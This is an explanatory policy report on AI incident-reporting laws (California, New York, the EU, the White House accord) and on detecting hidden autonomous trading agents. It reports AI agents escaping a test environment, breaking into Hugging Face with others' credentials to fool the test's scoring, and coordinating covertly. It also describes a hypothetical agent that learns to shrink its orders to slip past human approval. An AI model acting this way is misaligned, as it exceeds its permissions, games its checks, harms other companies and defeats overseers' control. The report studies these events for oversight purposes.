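The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the four kinds of incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

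The most useful difference may be when the reporting period starts. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. In New York, it will have 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under New York's rule, a company whose engineers had already seen the evidence could not easily gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

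New York also requires large developers to file a statement listing their owners, offices and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it at least every two years. They need the new office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The law is weaker in other ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The first annual report isn't due until January 2028. But the new office can make rules, so it may be able to fill some of the gaps without another vote.

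### The European Union

The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls its application to in-house models an open question, but argues that the Act covers most of them and describes four routes:

- A developer puts a system into service for its "own use" in the EU.
- It makes a system available on the EU market for business use, which could include use in its own business.
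- It is based in the EU, or has staff there who use the system.
- It runs the system abroad, but people in the EU use the output.

The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on companies that put a model "on the market", which seems to leave out models used only inside the company that developed them. Apollo Research argues that these models can still be covered, citing a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act. Under this recital, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code for a company's staff needs tools and access to files, so it would normally be part of such a system.

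The Act has two exceptions. It exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this narrowly, so that a model used to help build the company's next product would not qualify. The Act also exempts testing and development before a system goes into service, but it's unclear exactly where testing ends.

Kwon and Casper reach similar conclusions, but they cite Apollo Research's memorandum for much of this reading, so the two analyses are not independent. A court or the European Commission could disagree with both.

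Several developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out the details for the most powerful models. It requires them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the model is never released. But Kwon and Casper point out that developers must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the regulator mainly gets the developer's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. If Apollo Research is right that most in-house models count as on the market, the regulator should get detailed reports on those models too.

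### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December.

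By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

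None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government which models it uses in-house. The auditors could learn more than the state offices do if their contracts give them broad access, but each company will hire its own auditor.

The task force has separately told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the trigger was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The instruction is not a statute, so it's uncertain what would happen to a company that ignored it.

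An earlier federal order, from June, invites developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that this too is voluntary and that the government can't block a launch. A model a company never plans to launch might not be reviewed.

### Three gaps in the rules

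In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how AI laws treat internal deployment. New York has since finalised its law, and the accord is newer than their paper, so their criticisms need checking against the current texts.

The first gap is unclear scope, because neither state law yet defines "extensive" internal use. Kwon and Casper object to this and treat such use as the threshold for regulation, but the missing definition matters less than they suggest. In both laws, the term appears only in the list of topics that a developer's framework must cover, and the duty to send summaries doesn't depend on it.

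A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither law specifies how often or how thoroughly it must assess that risk. The developer must follow its own published framework, which has to explain how it assesses internal use. If the framework is vague, a new in-house model could do months of important work before the developer has any assessment to summarise.

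The second gap is that the rules rely on assessments at fixed points, while in-house systems change continuously. The final New York law doesn't close this gap. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company decides whether any single change was big enough to disclose.

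The EU code does better on paper because new tools or more computing power can trigger a fresh assessment. But the developer must first have reason to believe the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and the developer makes that judgment itself.

The third gap is that regulators must already know what to ask for. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department could only demand them from companies it already knew about.

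New York's registration rule partly closes this gap, since the new office will know which large developers to ask, though not which models they run. California has no register, but when its Department of Technology recommends changes to the legal definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no provision in either law for verifying those summaries independently.

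Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it can access sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. This would target risk well, but regulators would again depend on the company's description of the system. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

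### What should developers disclose?

Since the laws leave the contents of the reports mostly open, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer. They include models that are also available to the public, as long as the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. For each category they consider why a company might object:

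| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models differ from released ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing power they use | Rivals could work out the company's research strategy and speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and publish later; give only broad figures on computing power |
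| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals valuable working methods; high autonomy may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or the models themselves, could use the details to evade the safeguards | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
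| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes weak procedures; may discourage companies from examining themselves closely | Let outsiders review the procedures in confidence |

The replies on trade secrets and security are fairly convincing because companies already give outsiders some access. Anthropic let a staff member at METR, the AI safety research organisation, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report, which METR has published.

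Charnock and colleagues' replies to concerns about reputation are weaker. They accept that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from being alarmed by what it reads, but argue that finding problems early is in a developer's own interest. That is probably true of problems that would otherwise cause an expensive accident, but less clearly true of practices that mainly put other people at risk.

They also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that could later embarrass them. But a false record can only embarrass a developer if somebody discovers it is false, which is especially hard when the model never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are difficult to verify and call for stronger outside oversight.

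They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of its models changes significantly. For companies that find the full list too burdensome, they would prioritise four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do its in-house models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

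OpenAI could probably have given reassuring answers to the first and third questions in June 2026. It had monitoring tools, although staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June. A question about recent incidents would have been more revealing. Charnock and colleagues mention the value of disclosing such incidents, but the example questions in their table cover only how a company handles incidents, not which ones it has had.

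### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under that law. The remaining question is whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind requires that a catastrophic risk materialised. An autonomous cyberattack is one type of conduct the law covers, but rebuilding about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure is very unlikely to have cost $1 billion.

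The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The agents' behaviour at OpenAI fits this better than the break-in, which targeted another company. They left each other notes when they were meant to work separately, and METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the test's scoring system. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception.

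A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a scoring system is not a safety control and that the agents' conduct didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The first argument seems reasonable. The second is harder to accept because the models broke into another company without instructions, but the law doesn't define "materially". It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't use California's records law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

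On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A 15-day reporting period starting then would have ended on 4 August, but OpenAI announced the break-in publicly on 21 July. A report on the earlier signs would have mattered more.

For example, OpenAI staff discovered the takeover of an internal service on 5 July. If the company had recognised it as a reportable incident, its deadline would have been 20 July, more than five weeks before the public learned about it on 26 August. Reporting still depends on the company recognising the incident.

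New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, and if the models were operating partly in New York, the same uncertain definition would have applied with a shorter deadline. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July.

The EU code more plausibly covers the break-in, since it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that had signed the code would have had between 2 and 15 days to report. But the Act exempts testing before a system goes into service. That exemption may apply to the main model, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and the break-in began during a test. The Act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, at least from its release the same month.

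The White House accord didn't exist in July, and the task force's instruction to report incidents came in October.

### Do any of these rules cover a trading firm?

Suppose a Dutch trading firm with an office in New York lets a language model place orders without approval. If the firm buys access to the model, or downloads an open one and runs it unchanged, it is not a frontier developer in either state because it hasn't trained a model. It therefore does not have to report its internal use to either state.

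Fine-tuning, in which a firm trains an existing model further on its own data, is a less clear case. Both state laws count the computing power used in the original training and later fine-tuning. Suppose the model's maker used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the trading firm adds 10²³. The total is above the threshold, but the firm contributed only about 0.05% of it.

Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that only the computing power a firm used itself counts. If the computing power used to train the original model also counted, many small firms that adapt large open models would become frontier developers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court would probably count only the firm's own use.

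New York's law also sets penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This clause probably applies only to large frontier developers, because only they have a duty to file. But the law never defines "large frontier model", and read alone the clause might seem to cover a trading firm.

A firm that trained its own model from scratch could qualify if the model was general-purpose and large enough. A firm whose model was trained only to predict prices would not qualify, however much computing power the training used, because both laws cover only models that can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

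The EU AI Act applies to the Dutch firm because it covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. But it creates little duty to report, because it doesn't class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk and it places its duties for general-purpose models on the company that provides the model. The firm's duty to notify a regulator comes from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The White House accord covers only its six signatories.

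The model's developer might still have to report an accident at the trading firm. In both states, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its models, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its user's control. But a trading accident would rarely be large enough to reach the $1 billion threshold. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012, less than half that amount. Neither law counts falls in the value of shares towards the threshold, even if an AI system causes a crash that wipes billions off share prices.

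The developer also has to find out about the accident. A company that sells access to its model may see some of what a customer's agent does. The maker of an open model that the firm runs on its own machines would probably learn of the accident from the news, if at all.

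## Could suppliers, physical traces or employees expose what a firm keeps quiet?

A trading firm may have no duty to report its use of AI, but it still depends on outsiders and on its own staff. If it rents a model, the supplier handles every request. If it runs a model itself, it needs chips and electricity. Either way, somebody at the firm usually knows what the system can do without human approval.

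### What an AI supplier sees

When a fund's software sends a request to a rented model, the supplier receives the text, the time and the account to bill. It also sees tool calls, which are instructions from the model for the customer's software to do something, such as search the news or place an order. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, which the company classified using its own model, Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering, and finance was among several fields that each made up no more than a few per cent.

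In one group of calls, agents traded cryptocurrencies for profit. Claude rated their autonomy at 7.7 out of 10 on average, one of the highest averages of any group. So a supplier can find what looks like autonomous trading even if its customers disclose nothing.

But Anthropic could not tell whether these trades really happened. Suppose a fund's agent asks to sell 50,000 of a chipmaker's shares. The fund's software might send the order to a broker, show it to a trader for approval, or record it in a simulation. Anthropic would receive the same tool call in all three cases. It also could not reliably link a customer's separate requests, so it could not follow an agent from reading the news to placing the order.

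About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because, in its checks, Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there and rarely missed a real one. But Anthropic also says a person may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The supplier knows even less about how dangerous an agent's actions are. Claude gave the cryptocurrency trades an average risk of 2.2 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. But a single tool call doesn't show how much money the agent controls, what limits the broker enforces, or whether many other funds are selling the same shares.

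Suppliers see more when customers use a finished product. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that new users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. If a trading firm's programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic can see how independently it writes their code, but the finished trading program may run without connecting to Anthropic.

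A regulator could learn more by comparing a supplier's log with an exchange's order records. If the fund's sell orders always reached the exchange half a second after the matching tool calls, the trades would clearly be real, and no trader would have had time to approve them. This would be much better evidence than changes observed during ChatGPT outages. But the regulator would first have to know which supplier to ask.

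A cloud company that rents out computers usually sees less than a model supplier. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. To the cloud company, a fund that runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on eight rented chips may look just like a fund testing a conventional strategy on past market prices. If the fund buys its own machines, neither a cloud company nor a model supplier has any record of its requests.

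### What a supplier may pass on

Business contracts typically require an AI supplier to keep customers' data confidential, with exceptions for legal demands. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' data, and it restricts which customer records they can volunteer to the government. The Act predates language models, but a rented model plausibly counts as a processing service.

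A regulator with a subpoena can normally get basic account records, such as the customer's name and when they connected. The contents of the agent's requests usually require a warrant, which a civil regulator such as the SEC can't obtain, so it would probably have to demand them from the fund itself.

A July 2026 bill would let AI companies and security researchers share information about threats such as distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill probably wouldn't cover a fund that quietly lets a model trade, because the fund isn't attacking anyone.

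Trading firms have good reason to object to broader reporting, because their requests to a model may reveal their whole strategy. Suppliers could respond by publishing only combined figures, as Anthropic does. Its staff can't read the underlying requests, and its system drops any group of uses that comes from too few customers. But dropping small groups would also tend to remove a dangerous use found at only one or two firms.

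A supplier could instead tell a regulator in confidence that a financial firm's account is placing orders, without passing on the requests. This would protect the firm's trading strategy reasonably well. But it would give firms with something to hide a reason to move to an open-weight model on their own machines, so over time the reports would mostly cover firms that didn't mind being reported.

### Customer checks and agent identifiers

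Banks must check who their customers are, and some governments and researchers want cloud companies to do the same. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help hackers. A London hedge fund running a finished model would pass the identity check, and its use wouldn't be reported because it isn't training a model. Such checks are better suited to stopping customers who shouldn't have access than to finding out what legitimate customers are doing.

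Suppliers may not know who ends up with their products. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. That case involved enough chips to prompt several congressional hearings, whereas eight chips in a fund's server room would attract much less attention.

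An AI agent with an identifier would present a code whenever it contacted another company's system, and the code would show what the agent was and who was responsible for it. Anthropic cites Chan and colleagues (2024), who assessed such identifiers along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. With an identifier, a broker could tell whether a customer or her agent had placed an order, which brokers' records may not currently show.

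A firm that wanted to hide its agent could leave off the identifying code, and the agent's orders would look like those of a person or an ordinary program. An exchange could reject automated orders without a code, but it would need another way to recognise them. Codes would probably help most after accidents involving honest firms. They might not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and could have omitted their own code.

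### Looking for chips and power

A large data centre is hard to hide. Commercial satellites can photograph its site, cooling equipment and substation, and its owner has to apply to the grid operator for power. These traces could reveal a company training a frontier model, but a single trading agent uses far too little computing power to leave them.

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The newest models probably use more. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the company would need:

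10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

For the trading agent, suppose a fund downloads a model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 100 billion to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter used. If the agent processes 100 million tokens a day, enough to read over 7,000 earnings-call transcripts, it needs:

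2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A single H200 running at 40% could do that in about 14 hours. The fund needs more than one chip mainly because the model has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and eight H200s hold 1,128.

| | Training a frontier model | Running one trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Chips | About 32,000 | 8 |
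| Power | About 45 megawatts | About 11 kilowatts |
| Space | A large building | Part of one cabinet |

The training run uses about 55,000 times as many operations as the agent and 4,000 times as much power. The agent draws eleven kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles, so neither a satellite nor a grid operator would notice it. A smaller model trained only to predict prices might run on one ordinary computer.

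A trading firm that trains its own large models might need thousands of chips, which suppliers and grid operators could notice. That would be good evidence of heavy computing and some evidence of AI. It wouldn't show whether the models trade without approval or how much damage they could do.

AI developers can hide internal deployment inside known data centres. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's improvised message board. If each had used as much computing as the trading agent above, at the same efficiency, they would have needed about 700 chips, or 2% of the training cluster. An outside observer could not tell those chips from the ones serving customers.

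### What employees may report

Employees may be the best source on how autonomous and how dangerous a system is, because they may know whether a trader approves each order and what happened the last time the system went wrong. A firm that uses an open-weight model would also find employees harder to avoid than suppliers or physical traces, since somebody has to install and maintain the model.

Speaking up can be expensive, though. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

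SB 53 gives employees of frontier developers some protection as whistleblowers. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, to the authorities. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers that aren't illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this group probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read the definition more narrowly.

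The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that employees will struggle to estimate such numbers. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* is broader in one way. It covers any general-purpose "foundation model" that a frontier developer uses, so an employee could report a danger from a smaller model than the rest of SB 53 covers.

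An OpenAI engineer who wanted to report the agents' message board as a danger in May 2026 would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to a catastrophe. If she had evidence that OpenAI wasn't following its own published safety framework, that might have been easier to report, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors who blow the whistle. The California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This gap is serious because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Irregular, for example, ran tests behind accidents at four AI developers, but SB 53 wouldn't protect its staff if they reported what they saw.

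A company that punishes a whistleblower faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue. The bigger threat is that the employee can sue for damages. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly updates to the board.

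SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Insiders who spoke to the press helped expose both Meta's break-in and OpenAI's takeover of a German wiki. If they were employees, this law would have given them little protection.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. According to LawAI, it also covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. It applies to hedge funds as well as AI developers. But a trading program that could lose a fund's money, or even disrupt a market, may not count as a danger to public health or safety.

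### Federal proposals

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would create a similar protection nationally. Sayidali and colleagues say it would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill as protecting people who develop or deploy AI. If "deploy" includes using a bought model, the bill could also cover trading firms.

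Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California's protection alone. Gitau and Sayidali's group, AIWI, campaigns for whistleblowers and wants the bill to pass, so its criticisms are probably not meant to defeat it.

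In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* predicted that Congress would probably not vote on a compromise version until after the November elections. A draft of the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act that followed in July left them out, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As of early December 2026, the US therefore appears to have no federal whistleblower law written for AI.

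### Paying for information

Employees of trading firms can already report to the SEC, which pays for useful information about violations of securities law. If a tip leads to penalties and repayments of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10–30% of the money collected. The penalties in four cases from earlier sections show what this might be worth to someone who qualified:

| Case | Penalty | Possible award |
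|---|---|---|
| Global Predictions | $175,000 | None |
| Delphia | $225,000 | None |
| Knight Capital | $12 million | $1.2–3.6 million |
| Two Sigma | $90 million | $9–27 million |

The penalties against the two firms that exaggerated their AI were too small for a whistleblower to earn an award. Someone who reported Two Sigma's unprotected models in 2019 might have earned a large award, but only after waiting years for the SEC to finish the case.

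The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips for the year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.3 million, and denied claims from 275. These figures can't be used to calculate a tip's success rate, because most awards probably relate to tips from earlier years. Market manipulation was the most common subject, at 28%, but the report has no separate figure for AI.

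Awards have recently become rarer. The total fell from $255 million the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the next fiscal year. One quarter may not mean much, but these figures could reasonably discourage an employee deciding whether to risk her career.

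A bigger problem is that secretly using an autonomous system doesn't in itself break securities law. An employee could report a fund that told its clients a person approved every trade when nobody did. If the fund had said nothing to clients about how trades were approved, the employee might have no violation to report, however risky the system was.

Employees can report in confidence, which is a good answer to firms' objection that whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret confidentially to the government solely to report a suspected violation of law. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Whistleblowers may well misunderstand a system they see only part of, as firms also object, but a regulator can check their reports against the firm's logs before acting on them.

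A firm can also limit the number of potential whistleblowers. Bracket22, the one-man trading firm with four AI agents, has no employees who could report it. If more firms replace their staff with agents, fewer people will be able to know what those agents do.

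## Which rules would expose risky use by a firm that does not want to tell?

A regulator can't count on an employee coming forward, so it needs rules that bring risky systems to light even when nobody at the firm wants to talk. Most rules about AI ask firms to describe what they use. That works for a firm that knows what it is running and tells the truth about it. To see how rules cope with other firms, take four invented ones:

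- The unaware firm is a broker. Two of its programmers connected a rented language model to the order system to save time, and the managers believe it only drafts reports.
- The secretive firm is a hedge fund with a well-tested autonomous system, strict limits and complete logs. It tells outsiders only what the law requires.
- The concealing firm trades its own money. Its managers know that an agent trades alone, but they tell the regulator that a trader approves every order.
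- The developer is an AI company whose unreleased model has spent four months writing and running code on the company's own computers.

Many firms may be unaware of their own risky use. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites survey evidence that nearly all finance professionals know AI agents are being deployed, but a large majority report no working process for governing them.

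### Six rules and four firms

A public disclosure rule would require every firm to publish a yearly description of its autonomous systems. A confidential reporting rule would require firms to report to a regulator every three months. A registration rule would put each system that can choose or place trades on a register, and exchanges would refuse orders without a registered code. An incident rule would require firms to report accidents within days of discovering them. An inspection rule would let officials arrive unannounced and read a firm's logs. An audit rule would require each firm to hire an outside auditor to check its systems once a year and report to the regulator.

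| Rule | Existence | Autonomy | Danger | How soon | What the firm must admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Systems the firm names | The firm's description | Very little | Up to a year | Everything |
| Confidential reports | Systems the firm names | A fuller description | The firm's own assessment | Up to three months | Everything |
| Register tied to orders | Any system with its own code | Which program chose a trade, but not whether anyone approved it | Size and number of orders | About a day | What each code stands for |
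| Incident reports | Systems that have gone wrong | Often, once someone finds the cause | Harm that has already happened | Days after discovery | That an accident happened and AI was involved |
| Inspection of logs | Any system that leaves a log | Yes, if the log records approvals | Limits, blocked orders and near misses | Days once inspectors arrive, but they may not come for years | Little, if the logs are genuine |
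| Outside audit | Systems within the agreed scope | Yes, within that scope | Yes, within that scope | Up to a year | A complete list of systems |

The four firms would fare very differently:

| Rule | Unaware firm | Secretive firm | Concealing firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Files an honest but wrong statement | Reveals the system and perhaps its methods | Lies | Reveals the model to rivals too |
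| Confidential reports | Files an honest but wrong report | Reports accurately | Lies | Reports what it has assessed |
| Register tied to orders | May discover the system when the programmers need a code | Registers the system | Registers it as ordinary software | Has no orders to match |
| Incident reports | Reports if staff recognise the cause | Has little to report | Stays silent unless outsiders notice | Reports if it recognises the incident |
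| Inspection of logs | Learns about its own system | Passes | Has to falsify its logs | Has to open its computing records |
| Outside audit | Learns about the system if the scope is broad | Passes | Leaves the system off the list | Depends on the scope |

A public disclosure rule would most affect the careful but secretive fund, which needs the rule least, because the fund would have to reveal something valuable about its methods. Firms that are unaware of their AI use or concealing it would publish false statements. They would also file false confidential reports, but confidential reporting would keep the careful fund's methods from the public.

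If firms have a legal duty to report their use of autonomous AI agents, a firm that conceals an agent by filing a false statement commits a violation, which an employee who knows about the agent can report.

Incident reports work better if someone other than the firm must also file them. In 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, proposed that futures exchanges notify it of significant disruptions. An exchange has little reason to protect a firm that is hiding its use of AI, but it would report only accidents large enough to affect its market.

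For trading firms, the most promising combination is probably a register, so that a regulator knows where to look, and inspections to check what the firms say.

### An agent that stops asking for approval

At a hypothetical trading firm, an AI agent reads company news and prepares orders for a trader to approve. In February it prepares about 400 orders a day, averaging $240,000 each, and none goes out until she clicks to approve it. On Monday 2 March, a programmer adds a timer to clear a backlog. The software now sends any order below $100,000 if the trader hasn't responded within 30 seconds.

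The firm retrains the agent every night to get its trades done quickly, and the agent soon learns to propose smaller orders. By mid-March it is sending 1,600 a day, averaging $60,000 each. The trader approves about 100 of them, and the timer releases the other 1,500. The agent is now an autonomous AI system, though nobody decided to give it control. The firm still trades $96 million a day, so a cap on the daily total would not stop this.

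The firm's public statement from January says a trader approves every order. This was true when the firm wrote it, and the next statement isn't due for ten months. In April the compliance officer writes the quarterly report. She hasn't heard about the timer, so she repeats the January description. The firm files no incident report because nothing has gone wrong, and the auditor isn't due until November.

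The regulator can find an earlier clue in the register, where orders with the agent's code have become four times as numerous and a quarter of the size. But a conventional program that split each approved order into four would leave the same pattern, so the regulator has reason to ask the firm what changed but not yet to accuse it.

If the managers are honest, the letter may be enough, because they will ask the programmer, find the timer and switch it off. If they have already found the timer and want to hide it, they can reply that they installed a program to split orders. The regulator then needs records that show which explanation is true.

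### Records that would settle the matter

Meng and Chen conclude that public filings can't show whether shared AI models make markets more fragile. They want supervisors to have deployment dates, model suppliers and versions, data sources, the investment decisions that use a model's output, and records of human changes or overrides. They propose these records for comparing many institutions, but the records would also do much to settle a dispute with one firm. In such a dispute, supervisors would also benefit from a history of what the agent could do without approval and a list of the orders that the firm's safety limits blocked.

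| Record | What it would settle | What an inspector could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment date and later changes | When the agent's behaviour could have changed | Changes in the size or timing of orders |
| Supplier and version of the model | Which model to test, and which firms share it | The supplier's invoices and account records |
| Data sources | What the agent knew when it traded | Data suppliers' delivery records |
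| Decisions that use the model's output | Which trades the agent influenced | Order numbers at the exchange |
| Approvals, changes and overrides | Whether a person approved each trade | The times at which orders reached the exchange |
| History of permissions | When the firm allowed trading without approval | Changes in the software, and orders just below a limit |
| Blocked orders and losses | How dangerous the agent has been | Rejections by the broker or exchange, and account statements |

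An inspector could start with one day, such as 17 March, when the exchange received 1,600 orders with the agent's code. The firm must link each order to the decision behind it and each decision to an approval. If 400 approved decisions account for all the orders, the firm did install a program that splits decisions into multiple orders. If 1,500 orders have no approval, the agent has been trading on its own.

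An inspector who expected a separate click for each order would wrongly flag firms across the market, because conventional software often splits one approved sale into hundreds of small orders.

A firm concealing its use of an autonomous trading agent might produce a log showing that a trader approved 1,600 orders in one day. Over six and a half hours of trading, that is about one approval every 15 seconds without a break. If a 30-second timer actually approved the orders, the log would show a long series of approvals exactly 30 seconds after the agent proposed each order, whereas a person's response times vary. The firm would also find it hard to explain approvals made when building records place the trader elsewhere.

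Rejection records can also help show whether anyone is reviewing the agent's proposals. Suppose the trader turned down one proposal in 20 during February and none of the next 30,000. The agent may have improved, but more likely nobody was reading its proposals. This check also works when a person clicks on every order but has stopped exercising judgment.

A capable firm could invent click times that look human, but it would have more trouble faking records it doesn't control. If the firm rents its model, a constant gap of 30 seconds between the supplier's log and the exchange's records would reveal the timer, even if the firm had faked its own log.

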